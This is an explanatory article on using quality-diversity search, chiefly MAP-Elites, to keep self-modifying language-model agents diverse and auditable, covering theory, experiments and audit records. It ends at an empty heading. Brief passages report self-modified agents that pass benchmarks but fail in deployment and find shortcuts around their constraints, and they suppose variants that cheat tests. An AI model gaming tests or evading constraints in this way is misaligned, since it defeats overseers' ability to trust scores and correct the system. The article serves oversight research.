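# Can quality-diversity search keep self-modifying AI systems diverse and inspectable?

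## What self-modification by language models is, and what "diverse" and "inspectable" would mean

In evolutionary search, a program produces many candidate solutions, measures how good each one is, and makes new candidates by altering the better ones. Each candidate is a *variant*, and its result on a test is its *quality score*. *Mutation* makes a child by altering a parent variant, and *selection* is the rule for which variants become parents and which are dropped. The current variants make up the *population*. Some searches also keep an *archive* of earlier variants that can become parents later.

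In older work, mutation was mostly random. The program swapped fragments of code or shifted numbers, and many children were worse than their parents or did not run at all. A large language model, a neural network that has learned from text and can write code, can do the mutation instead. It reads the parent and the parent's test results, then writes a child. When the program being revised is an AI system built around a language model, the process is self-modification.

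Quality-diversity search is a branch of evolutionary search that looks for a collection of solutions that behave differently from one another, each as good as possible of its kind. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best solution found in each of many behavioural niches. Such an archive might keep a self-modifying system diverse, and it might leave a record that a person can check. Evidence for one of these benefits is often not evidence for the other.

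Diversity and inspectability both depend on the difference between a program's text and its behaviour. Renaming every variable in a bug-fixing agent's code changes text throughout the program but not what the agent does. Raising its retry limit from 1 to 9 changes one character, but the agent may then solve tasks it previously failed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, which makes its quality score an estimate. If an agent solves half of 50 independent tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a child scoring 54% against its parent's 50% may be no better.

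### The loop

Programs that revise themselves are much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their history back through EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and prune unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would by contrast rewrite its code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Present-day systems mostly skip the proof and instead make a change, test the modified version and look at its score.

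The usual loop has six steps: evaluate the current variant, diagnose its failures, propose a change, implement it, evaluate the new variant, and keep or discard it. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a version in which four agents share the work. An execution agent attempts a batch of training tasks and records each step. An evaluation agent identifies the failures. An optimisation agent groups and diagnoses the errors and writes candidate updates, and a gate agent checks each update's quality and performance before it enters a pool of snapshots. At the end of each pass through the batches, the snapshot that scores best on separate validation tasks becomes the final version for that pass.

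*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) gives a compact notation for the evaluation step. Let *M* be the language model, *E* the environment in which it works, and *H* the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model that make it an agent. Then

$$\tau \sim \text{Run}(M, H, E), \qquad y = J(\tau).$$

Running the model, *M*, in its harness, *H*, produces a record of actions, τ, and an assessment procedure, *J*, turns that record into a score, *y*. The wavy sign means that τ is random, so a second run can give a different τ. When the system modifies its harness, it uses earlier records and scores to revise *H* into *H′*, while *M* stays fixed.

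The same paper distinguishes *self-evolution*, the process of updating, from *self-improvement*, a gain established by comparison. A system can update itself many times without achieving self-improvement in this sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

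*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as self-evolving only if the agent decides when to change and what to modify, without human approval at each step. People may still set the outer limits, such as which files the agent can touch. This condition separates self-evolution from the much larger volume of ordinary programming that language models now do at the companies that build them. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the securities filing summarised by 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The company also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that some components of AI research were becoming automated with humans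 still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. At Anthropic, however, the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

### What the model can change

A language model can rewrite the harness around a frozen model, the code that defines or trains a model, or the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its output). Ren and colleagues distinguish only between weights and harness, which they call a "scaffold". They note that harness changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes are slower and consolidate a gain across many tasks. Training code is a separate category here because a person can read a change to it as easily as a change to a harness, but the change shows its effect only after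 someone has trained a model with the code.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI has built code-writing systems of both kinds. Its Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own codebase. In an earlier project, a language model wrote DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training models on preferences, through a generational evolutionary loop. Another Sakana system, ShinkaEvolve, produced a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for spreading work evenly inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of the network. With DiscoPOP and ShinkaEvolve, the language model changed how models are trained, but its own weights did not change.

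*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists self-correction training and test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps learning from rewards while it works on the test problems, as direct changes to weights. A system can also combine categories. In *Evo²* (2026), a single model proposes harness edits, reflects on how they turned out, and is then trained on the outcomes. The retrained model guides the next round of edits.

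Most published self-modifying agents change only the harness. *HarnessX* (2026) describes research on self-evolving agents as the study of how a system can improve without retraining its underlying model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey, finds that most of these systems evolve only one component of the harness, such as the prompt or the memory, and freeze the rest. Keeping the model fixed limits how far the experiments generalise, because a population of harnesses around one model shares all of its knowledge and blind spots, however different the harnesses look.

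### Three senses of diversity

*Diversity of structure* is difference in what the variants are made of: their prompts, code or weights. For text, we can measure it by counting the edits needed to turn one variant into another, or by checking whether two agents contain different components. This kind of diversity takes the least computation to measure, because the variants don't have to be run, but it is also the easiest to overstate by accident. If a language model rewords a prompt in 40 ways, the texts will differ, but the resulting agents may all behave the same way.

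*Diversity of behaviour* is difference in what the variants do, such as which tasks they solve, which tools they call, how many steps they take or how much they cost to run. An average score hides most of these differences. Suppose two agents each solve 25 of 50 tasks. Their *population task coverage*, the share of tasks solved by at least one variant, is 50% if they solve the same 25 tasks and 100% if they have no solved tasks in common, though each agent's score is the same in both cases. Randomness also distorts this measure, because two copies of one agent will solve slightly different sets of tasks by luck. A fair test of behavioural diversity therefore has to compare the population with repeated runs of a single variant.

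*Diversity of ancestry* is difference in descent. If every surviving variant descends from one parent three generations ago, the population has a shallow family tree, however different its members look. If the tree has several old branches, the search has kept more than one line of development open. Separate branches can still come to resemble one another, which biologists call convergent evolution. Sakana reports a form of this in its Digital Red Queen project, in which language models wrote programs that fought each other inside a simulated computer.

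In a search for better agents, diversity of behaviour ultimately matters most, and the other two senses matter mainly as possible routes to it. An auditor may weigh the three differently. If ten agents pass the same tests by ten different methods, they are redundant to a developer, but an auditor can examine all ten methods and may notice that one of them is a cheat.

### Four questions for an auditor

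*Inspectability*, as a property of a search, is whether an outsider can reconstruct what happened in it. It asks less than understanding the inner workings of a neural network. It comes down to four questions:

1. Which variants exist?
2. What changed in each one?
3. Where did each one come from?
4. Why did the search keep it?

They matter because when no person approves each change, people can review individual changes only afterwards, and only as well as the records allow.

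A record of which variants exist has to include enough information to run them again. In the notation above, a score depends on *M*, *H*, *E* and *J*, so rerunning a variant requires the exact versions of the model, the environment and the assessment procedure as well as the stored harness.

An auditor can see what changed in a harness by comparing the old and new files line by line. The language model's own summary of its edit is less reliable because it may omit a side effect or describe a change that the code does not make. Comparing two sets of weights yields millions or billions of changed numbers, from which a reader can learn almost nothing. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* does not count routine appending of logs under fixed rules as a change to the harness, but learning reusable procedures or changing the memory policy can count as one. An auditor who looks only at code would therefore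 miss changes that an agent makes to itself through its notes.

Recording one parent for each variant is simple, but it can leave out some of the variant's origins. A system may show the language model several earlier variants at once, in which case the new variant in effect has several parents. In *Evo²*, the outcomes of harness edits also train the model that writes later edits, so experiments outside a variant's own line of descent can influence it.

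The reason for keeping a variant consists of the selection rule, the scores it used and the test that produced those scores. The test can change between rounds. The July survey describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a design in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, with no fixed benchmark. A score of 60% in one round and the same score in a later round then come from different tests, so a record of the scores alone would be misleading.

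Complete answers to all four questions would still not tell an auditor whether a variant is safe. From its own two years of experience, Sakana lists self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. For these variants, the true answer to "why did the search keep it?" is that it scored well. *HarnessX* interprets earlier work as evidence that "observability is essential for stable self-improvement", but that claim is about what the loop needs to keep working, and logs that meet this need may not be useful to an outside reader.

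### Why a single winner might be a problem

The simplest search keeps one variant, replaces it whenever a child scores higher, and discards everything else. It can stall when two changes help only in combination. Suppose a software repair agent solves 20 of 50 tasks. A tool that runs the software's tests would help a great deal, but only if the agent's prompt also includes an instruction to read the output. The tool alone clutters the agent's context and lowers its score to 19, while the instruction alone refers to a tool the agent doesn't have. A search that accepts only improvements rejects each change and never reaches the combination, but one that keeps the variant that scored 19 can add the instruction a generation later.

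How much this matters depends on the mutation operator, the procedure that turns parent into child. A random operator would almost never make both changes in one step, but a capable language model might well write the tool and the instruction together, leaving no dip to cross. A search can also cross a dip without keeping many variants, by restarting or backtracking. Ren and colleagues mention the success-story algorithm, a method from the 1990s that backtracks to undo earlier self-modifications. Testing weaker variants also leaves fewer tests for the best one, so the case for an archive depends on experiments that compare it with a single-winner search on the same budget.

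The other worry is that keeping only the winner leaves nothing to compare it with. Suppose a search tests 20 equally good variants, each of which solves half of 50 tasks on average. The best of them will score around 63% by chance, and anyone who sees only that score would mistake it for a 13-point gain. If the search kept the other 19, an auditor could run all 20 on fresh tasks and find that the winner is no better than the rest. The auditor could also compare a winner with its parent to find out which edit made the difference, or look for a variant that scores nearly as well without some troubling feature.

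A single-winner search could supply much of this by saving its rejected variants to disk. People could then inspect them, but the search would be no more diverse, because the rejected variants would never become parents. Evolutionary archives use their stored variants as parents for new ones, and they come in two main forms. A *lineage archive* keeps every working variant together with its parent and does not group them by behaviour. A *niche archive*, such as the one MAP-Elites builds, groups variants by behaviour and keeps only the best in each group, so a variant that is replaced is lost unless the software also keeps a log.

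## How MAP-Elites maintains niches, and what its rules guarantee

### From novelty search to local competition

The idea behind niche archives began as an answer to *deception*, where following a rising score leads a search away from its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares deception to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, because you have to push them together first. Such an intermediate step is called a *stepping stone*, and a score that measures closeness to the goal may not reward it.

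Three years earlier, Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had proposed a drastic remedy. Their *novelty search* ignores quality and rewards each variant for behaving unlike earlier ones. The program summarises the behaviour of a variant *x* as a point in a space, then computes its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

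$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here μᵢ is the *i*th nearest neighbour, taken from the current population and an archive of past variants. In the 2011 version, a variant whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters that archive permanently, so the search gains little by returning to behaviour it has already found.

The 2011 experiments used simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A goal-driven search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. Novelty search recorded only where each robot stopped, and rewarded it for stopping somewhere new. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the goal-driven search. On the harder maze, the goal-driven search succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, no better than a search that chose parents at random, which succeeded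 in 4.

Rewarding novelty alone is not enough when the measured features don't reflect whether a variant works. A search for new body shapes, for example, can fill up with creatures that cannot move. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, therefore added a second reward for moving better than the creatures with the most similar bodies. A slow type of body could then survive if it moved well for its type. Their method found more kinds of working creature in a single run than global competition did, but its best creatures were less fit. When the population size is fixed, giving places to new niches leaves fewer for improving old ones.

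### The algorithm

In novelty search with local competition, each variant competes with whichever variants happen to be nearby, and the population can move quickly into an empty region, fill it, and return just as quickly. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which keeps the local competition but divides the space of behaviours into fixed *cells* before the search starts. The variant that holds a cell is its *elite*, and the features that determine a variant's cell are its *descriptor*.

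*DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the algorithm to evolve training questions for a language model, states it compactly with three functions. A quality function *f* gives each variant a score, a descriptor function *d* gives its features, and a mutation operator *q* turns a parent into a child. The search then runs as follows:

1. Evaluate some initial variants and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping the best if several match the same cell.
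2. Choose an elite *x* at random, with equal probability for every occupied cell.
3. Make a child, *x′* = *q*(*x*).
4. Run the child and record its quality, *f*(*x′*), and its descriptor, *d*(*x′*).
5. Look up the cell that contains *d*(*x′*). If the cell is empty, the child takes it. If an elite *y* holds it, the child replaces *y* only when *f*(*x′*) > *f*(*y*). Otherwise the program discards the child.
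6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Selection pressure comes almost entirely from step 5. A weak elite in an isolated cell is as likely to become a parent as the best variant in the archive.

Two numbers usually summarise the outcome. If the archive *A* has *K* cells, and *A*(*c*) is the elite in cell *c*, then

$$\text{archive coverage} = \frac{\left|\{c : A(c) \neq \varnothing\}\right|}{K}, \qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{c\,:\,A(c) \neq \varnothing} f(A(c)).$$

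Reported coverage depends on how it is calculated and on the rule for admitting solutions to cells. Some researchers simply count the filled cells. Mouret and Clune divide that count by the number of cells that could possibly hold something, which they estimate by counting the cells that any run of any method filled. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), coverage was complete from the first seed when one sound could take every cell in which it beat the occupant. When each sound could take only one cell, coverage reached 57.4%.

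QD-score combines quality with coverage, but coverage can dominate, so a rising QD-score may only mean that more cells are filled. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) compared runs of a related algorithm on a simulated walking robot and found that QD-score had a correlation of 0.998 with coverage and −0.39 with the best individual's score.

### A worked grid

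The software repair agent from the previous section solves 20 of 50 tasks. An archive for its descendants could have nine cells, one for each combination of the component that the latest edit changed (prompt, tools or control code) and token use per task (low, medium or high). Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and they largely determine its running cost. The original agent has no edit to classify, so it stays outside the grid. The search then makes seven proposals, whose scores are invented and assumed to be exact.

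| Proposal | Parent | Component edited | Token use | Tasks solved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Prompt | Low | 22 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | 1 | Tools (adds a test runner) | Medium | 19 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | 1 | Prompt | Low | 21 | Loses to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Control code | High | 27 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | 2 | Prompt (explains the test runner) | Medium | 31 | Fills an empty cell |
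| 6 | 4 | Control code | High | 29 | Replaces 4 |
| 7 | 5 | Tools | Medium | 26 | Replaces 2 |

The archive ends up like this, with the number of the proposal in brackets:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | 22 (1) | 31 (5) | empty |
| **Tools** | empty | 26 (7) | empty |
| **Control code** | empty | empty | 29 (6) |

Four of nine cells hold an elite, so archive coverage is 44%. The QD-score is 22 + 31 + 26 + 29 = 108.

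A search that keeps only the best variant would accept proposal 1, reject 2 and 3, and accept 4 and 6. It would never make proposal 5, whose parent it had rejected, or proposal 7, which descends from 5. It would then have one agent that solves 29 tasks, while the best elite in the grid solves 31. But it would also have two proposals left, and either might produce an agent that solves more than 31.

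Archive coverage does not indicate population task coverage. The same four elites might together solve all 50 tasks, or only the 31 that proposal 5 solves on its own.

### The 2015 experiments

Mouret and Clune tried MAP-Elites on three problems. The first was to evolve neural networks that take eight pixels as input and output whether there is an object on both the left and the right. The map had 512 by 512 cells, with a network's connection cost on one axis and its modularity (how far it splits into separate parts) on the other. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, running each 20 times.

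The experiment used four measures, each relative to the best result that any run had found: the best single score, the average quality across all cells (counting empty cells as zero), the average quality across filled cells only, and coverage. MAP-Elites beat the other three methods on every measure (*p* < 10⁻⁷). The win on best single score is the surprising one, because the ordinary algorithm searched only for that. The paper's main text gives the size of the experiment as 10,000 evaluations, but its methods section lists 10,000 batches of 2,000. Only the second figure makes sense for a map of 262,144 cells.

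The second problem was to design soft robots from a 10 by 10 by 10 block of voxels (small cubes), each empty or made of muscle, soft tissue or stiff "bone". A robot's quality was the distance it covered in ten simulated seconds. The map's axes were the percentage of bone and the percentage of the block that the robot filled. MAP-Elites again had higher coverage and higher average quality across all cells than two other evolutionary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity (*p* < 0.002). But its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs, and its filled cells had lower average quality (*p* < 0.01), MAP-Elites having spread its evaluations over far more cells. Only 20 of the 30 planned runs had finished when Mouret and Clune wrote up the results.

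For the third, they built a real arm from three motors and lengths of washing-machine drain pipe. The task was to find the greatest height the arm's tip could reach at each of 64 horizontal positions. MAP-Elites found high points along the whole range, while random sampling and a regular grid of joint angles both did poorly in parts of it. The text and the methods section again give different numbers of evaluations for MAP-Elites (640 or 420), and Mouret and Clune considered the data too preliminary for reliable statistics.

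That caution applies to the whole paper. Mouret and Clune released it as an early draft because other researchers were already using the algorithm and wanted something to cite. They planned to redo every experiment and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about how well MAP-Elites performs. The results support the claim that MAP-Elites fills maps better than methods that aren't trying to fill them. They are mixed on whether it finds a better single solution, with one clear win and one tie.

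### Stepping stones, and when they provably help

Mouret and Clune also traced where the elites in the neural network experiment came from. Most had parents in nearby cells, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across the map. Over many generations, however, the lineages of four randomly chosen elites passed through many different regions before reaching their final cells. This fits the stepping-stone argument for a niche archive, which is that a good solution of one kind may descend from a mediocre solution of another kind that a search for the first kind alone would have discarded. They also cite a separate experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell at a time.

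All four lines began with the same randomly generated network. An archive can therefore be diverse in behaviour even if all its members share a single ancestor, and the replacement rule does not prevent one founder's descendants from filling every cell.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) strengthens the argument with a mathematical analysis of running times. It compares MAP-Elites with a standard algorithm that has the same mutation operator and can hold the same number of variants. A child competes with the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites, but with the worst member of the whole population in the standard algorithm, so any gap in performance must come from that difference.

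One of their problems is to choose at most *k* of *n* sets that together contain as many items as possible. The descriptor is the number of sets chosen, so there are *n* + 1 cells. They prove that MAP-Elites needs an expected O(*n*²(log *n* + *k*)) evaluations to find *k* sets that contain at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the greatest possible number of items. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

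In the proof, the search first works down to the empty selection, which has its own cell, and then moves from cell to cell by adding one set at a time. For any elite with *i* sets, there is always a set that closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the optimum when added. The chance of choosing that elite as the parent and adding exactly that set is at least 1/(*en*(*n* + 1)), so each step takes at most *en*(*n* + 1) evaluations on average, and *k* steps are enough. A selection of three sets scores worse than a good selection of ten, but the two are in different cells and never compete, so the smaller one remains available to build on.

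The standard algorithm can get trapped. One example is a network with two groups of nodes, one about twice the size of the other, in which every node links to every node in the opposite group. The task is to choose about a third of the nodes so that they touch as many links as possible. Choosing the whole smaller group is best because it touches every link, while choosing only from the larger group touches about half. From there, swapping in a few nodes from the smaller group lowers the score, so a single mutation has to swap many nodes at once to improve it. Qian and colleagues prove that the expected time to find anything better is at least exponential in *n*.

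The proof of this result depends on an unlucky start whose probability shrinks exponentially with *n*. The wait after such a start is long enough to dominate the average anyway, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary run would be slow.

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) compares MAP-Elites with simpler searches, and its results apply to typical runs. The problems are functions that score strings of *n* zeros and ones, where changing any zero to a one, and nothing else, always raises the score. On some of these functions, a search that keeps only its best string and mutates too aggressively takes exponential time with high probability. MAP-Elites, with the number of ones as its descriptor, needs O(*n*² log *n*) evaluations on average at any of the mutation rates the paper considers. A simple local search solves all these problems faster, in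 O(*n* log *n*). So the archive helps when the mutation operator is badly tuned, but a simple search with a suitable operator is faster. This fits the doubt in the previous section about whether a capable language model needs stepping stones as much as a random operator does.

Some problems need a solution in every cell of the map. Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*, use MAP-Elites to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, with one cell for each pair. Any section of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so MAP-Elites can extend the optimal route in one cell to produce a longer one for another. They prove that mutation alone fills every cell with an optimal route in O(*n*²Δ max{ℓ, log *n*}) evaluations, where Δ is the largest number of links at any point and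 ℓ is the largest number of links in a shortest route. Joining routes from two cells can speed this up. Classical algorithms already solve the problem efficiently, and Dang and colleagues chose it to understand how MAP-Elites works.

For each of these theorems, someone who understood the problem chose a descriptor that fitted it. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zero and one at selected positions is enough to invalidate one of their proofs. The theorems show that a niche archive can help a great deal, but nobody knows a descriptor that fits the design of coding agents in this way, so whether an archive will help with that task remains open.

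Experimenters can borrow the design, though. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps the best 625 candidates overall, in a search for short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. Both algorithms use the same encoding, quality function and mutation operator, and each evaluates 512 candidates per iteration for 5,000 iterations. The paper also points out that if one correct pattern anywhere in the final population counts as success, an archive has many chances to succeed by luck, so the comparison needs to be repeated after removing redundant patterns.

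### What the rules guarantee, and what they assume

Write *fₜ*(*c*) for the recorded score of the elite in cell *c* after *t* proposals. The replacement rule ensures that, for every occupied cell,

$$f_{t+1}(c) \geq f_t(c).$$

An occupied cell never becomes empty, and its recorded quality never falls. Archive coverage and the best recorded score therefore never fall, and neither does QD-score, provided scores are never negative. These guarantees hold for any mutation operator. A language model that proposed the same edit a thousand times would waste compute, but it could not empty an occupied cell.

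The guarantee applies to the cell, not its occupant, and holds only if the cells are fixed. Calamita and colleagues studied an alternative, Dominated Novelty Search, which has no grid. After each batch of children, it ranks them together with the existing archive and cuts the list to a fixed size, so a variant can lose its place at any time because of changes in a distant part of the behaviour space. Only about 4% to 13% of children entered the archive, depending on the task. Parents with short lines of descent were more likely to have a child that entered, while parents with long ones were more likely to have a child that was still there 1,000 generations later. The number of children admitted would therefore have been a poor measure of lasting diversity.

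Their experiments also show that diversity depends on how parents are chosen as well as on what the archive keeps. On one task they replaced the random choice of parents with a strong preference for high scorers. The archive's coverage of the behaviour space dropped from over 99% to 52%, while the best score barely changed. In MAP-Elites the same preference could not empty a cell, but it could well leave many cells unfilled. Mouret and Clune tried several other preferences, such as favouring elites next to empty cells, and in preliminary tests none did better than choosing parents uniformly at random.

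Everything else depends on assumptions, starting with whether mutation can reach the cells. A cell can stay empty because no possible variant belongs there or because the search hasn't found one, and the archive looks the same in both cases. Bossek and Sudholt prove that when MAP-Elites searches bit strings of length *n*, with one cell for each possible number of ones, it visits every cell in an expected O(*n*² log *n*) evaluations, whatever the quality function. Finding the best string in each cell can take much longer. The middle cell contains roughly 2ⁿ/√*n* strings, and if only one of them scores well, the search may need exponential time to find it.

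Wide cells can be harder to cross than narrow ones. Suppose each cell covers *k* consecutive counts of ones, and more ones means a higher score. The elite in each cell then climbs to the upper edge of its range, so a mutation has to flip *k* ones at once to reach the cell below. The expected time grows exponentially with *k*. These results apply to random mutation. Changes made by language models are less evenly spread, and in later experiments they can repeatedly lead back to a few niches.

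The second assumption is that descriptors mean what they are supposed to mean. In the worked grid, proposal 5 counts as a prompt edit because the label describes only the last edit, but the agent also contains the test runner it inherited from proposal 2. A reader who took the prompt row as a comparison of prompts would give the wording credit that belongs partly to the test runner. Descriptors written or assigned by a language model add another source of error, which later experiments examine.

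Someone also has to decide how many cells there should be. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) calls this division the main challenge in using MAP-Elites, because the right answer varies widely between problems. With three levels per feature, two features make 9 cells and ten make 59,049. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) explains that too many cells reduce quality because variants rarely compete, while too few reduce diversity because variants compete constantly. If each evaluation runs an agent on 50 tasks, a grid with tens of thousands of cells is too large for most budgets.

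A grid also requires somebody to define the features and their limits beforehand, as Janmohamed and Cully (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*. They describe a method called AURORA that avoids this by using a neural network to learn the features from records of what the variants did. When the network retrains, the features of existing variants change, so the method has to remove every variant from the archive and add it again. Two variants that used to be far apart may now be close enough to compete, so niches are no longer guaranteed to persist. Learned features also have no obvious names, which makes the archive harder for an auditor to interpret.

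MAP-Elites also can't add new kinds of cell to its original grid. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that it therefore cannot produce open-ended evolution, in which new ways of living keep creating further niches. If a coding agent began to delegate work to copies of itself, the nine-cell grid would group it with all the other agents under control code.

The last assumption is that scores are reliable. The default algorithm tests each variant once and never revisits the result. An agent that solves 50% of tasks on average may score 60% on a lucky run, take a cell, and then keep it from a better agent that averages 55%. A cell's true quality can also fall, even though its recorded quality never does, because a lucky child can replace a stronger elite. In the worked grid, proposal 3 lost to proposal 1 by one task out of 50, a gap that chance could easily produce. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) gives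 a general approach to problems with noisy or uncertain scores. Noise is also a practical difficulty in the experiments on agents.

### A map is not a log

A finished archive shows how quality varies with the chosen features, and sometimes it reveals things nobody was looking for. In the soft robot experiment, Mouret and Clune could see that robots with more bone were slower at almost every body size. They also noticed a long, thin island of fast robots on the map where the body filled about 7% of the block. These robots turned out to be upright sheets one voxel thick, which did well because of some quirk in the simulator. The sheets were obvious on the map, but a search that returned a single fast robot might have produced one of them or missed them entirely.

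For an auditor, this is the most attractive property of a niche archive, because a shortcut would look like a group of variants that do suspiciously well under odd conditions. But the island of thin robots was visible because one axis happened to measure how much of the block a robot filled. If the axes had been bone and, say, colour, the thin robots would have been scattered among the others, and a reader might well have missed what they had in common. In a coding agent, the features that would expose cheating may be ones nobody thought to measure.

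Machines and people can also use such maps to make decisions. Mouret and Clune describe a robot that uses a stored map of ways to move when damage stops its usual one from working. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to planning how people spend their time, with two kinds of map. In one, the cells divide up the decision variables, so a reader can compare good plans across the full range of choices. In the other, the cells divide up the objectives, which shows the trade-offs between them. With either map, the reader still has to work out why the good plans are good.

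The replacement rule limits what an archive can show about its past. Three of the seven proposals in the worked example are missing from the final grid. Proposal 3 never got in, and proposals 2 and 4 lost their cells. A better variant replaced proposal 2, which was the parent of the best agent and the only evidence that the test runner did harm until the prompt explained it. An auditor with only the final grid could see which elites exist and which cells they hold, but could not compare proposal 5 or proposal 6 with its parent, or see which rivals any elite had beaten. The auditor could answer the first of the previous section's four questions only for the survivors, and the fourth only in part. Answering the second and third would take records that MAP-Elites doesn't require.

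A system can easily keep the variants that MAP-Elites discards by saving every variant, with its parent, scores and descriptor, before applying the replacement rule. Mouret and Clune needed some such record to draw their family trees. For the methods they compared with MAP-Elites on the neural network problem, they stored every candidate and worked out afterwards which was the best in each cell. An auditor can therefore build a map from a complete log, even if the search had no niches, and can redraw it with new axes. But an auditor can't recover the complete log from a map, because the map doesn't contain the variants that lost.

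The detail in a log limits what researchers can measure from it later. On two of their three tasks, Calamita and colleagues saved the archive only every tenth generation, so they could not measure survival over ten generations on those tasks. With their largest archives, they ran out of memory for one of their measures of ancestry.

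## Experiments on the language model as mutation operator

The guarantees of MAP-Elites hold for any mutation operator, but the number of cells a search fills depends on which children the operator makes. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, the standard operator puts a randomly generated fragment at a random point in the parent program. A language model makes much better edits, but in most settings tested it also keeps returning to the same few kinds of program.

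### A model that learned from programmers' edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) began this line of research. Code repositories store each change as a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added, with a short message explaining the change. The paper used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned to predict the diff from the old file and the message. During the search, the model mutated a parent program by writing a diff based on the program and one of three stock messages, which asked for a change to a function, a change to its parameters or a small change.

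One experiment compared the diff model with random mutation at repairing a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. The function contained up to five bugs, and each operator had to repair them all in a single step. The first four bugs were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong divisor. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and it never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts. The diff model did repair all five, and its success rate dropped only when the wrong divisor was added.

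Random mutation has to get each repair right independently, so its chance of getting them all right is the product of the individual chances. A model trained on human edits has learned that related changes are made together, and that someone who corrects one misnamed variable usually corrects the others. The same ability would let a model add the test runner and its instruction in one step. But the experiment had a correct answer that looked like ordinary code, and it measured how often each operator found that answer, not how varied the operator's edits were.

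The main experiment evolved Python programs that build Sodaracers, two-dimensional robots made of masses and oscillating springs. The diff model had not been trained on any Sodaracer examples. A robot's quality was the distance it travelled on flat ground. Its descriptor was its height, width and mass, each divided into twelve ranges, giving 1,728 cells. Each run began with one hand-written program and used 1,024,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites filled almost the whole map from nearly all the starting programs. Runs that began with a square robot reached the heavy cells slowly, because the program first had to evolve loops or functions that could join many squares together.

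Lehman and colleagues then trained the diff model on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted in the first runs, so the training data included poor robots with unusual shapes as well as good ones. The retrained model wrote more diffs that applied cleanly and ran, filled more cells and reached a higher QD-score. In preliminary tests, a second round of retraining helped less than the first.

Lehman and colleagues also trained new models on the programs the archive had accepted, leaving out the weakest in each cell. Samples from these models covered about as many cells as an equal number of programs drawn from the training data, so the models had learned the archive's variety. In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to teach a model to write a suitable robot for a given terrain. In early tests the model drifted towards one program that did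 reasonably well on several terrains, so they chose terrains that no single robot could handle. The final models wrote different robots for different terrains, but nearly always wrote the same robot when given the same terrain again.

A year later, *Language Model Crossover* (2023) avoided specialised training by putting several parent programs into the prompt as examples and letting an ordinary code model continue the pattern. On the Sodarace task with MAP-Elites, more examples generally helped, and about 30% of the children from a 6-billion-parameter model were valid robots. Current systems often work similarly.

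### What a learned operator does to the assumptions

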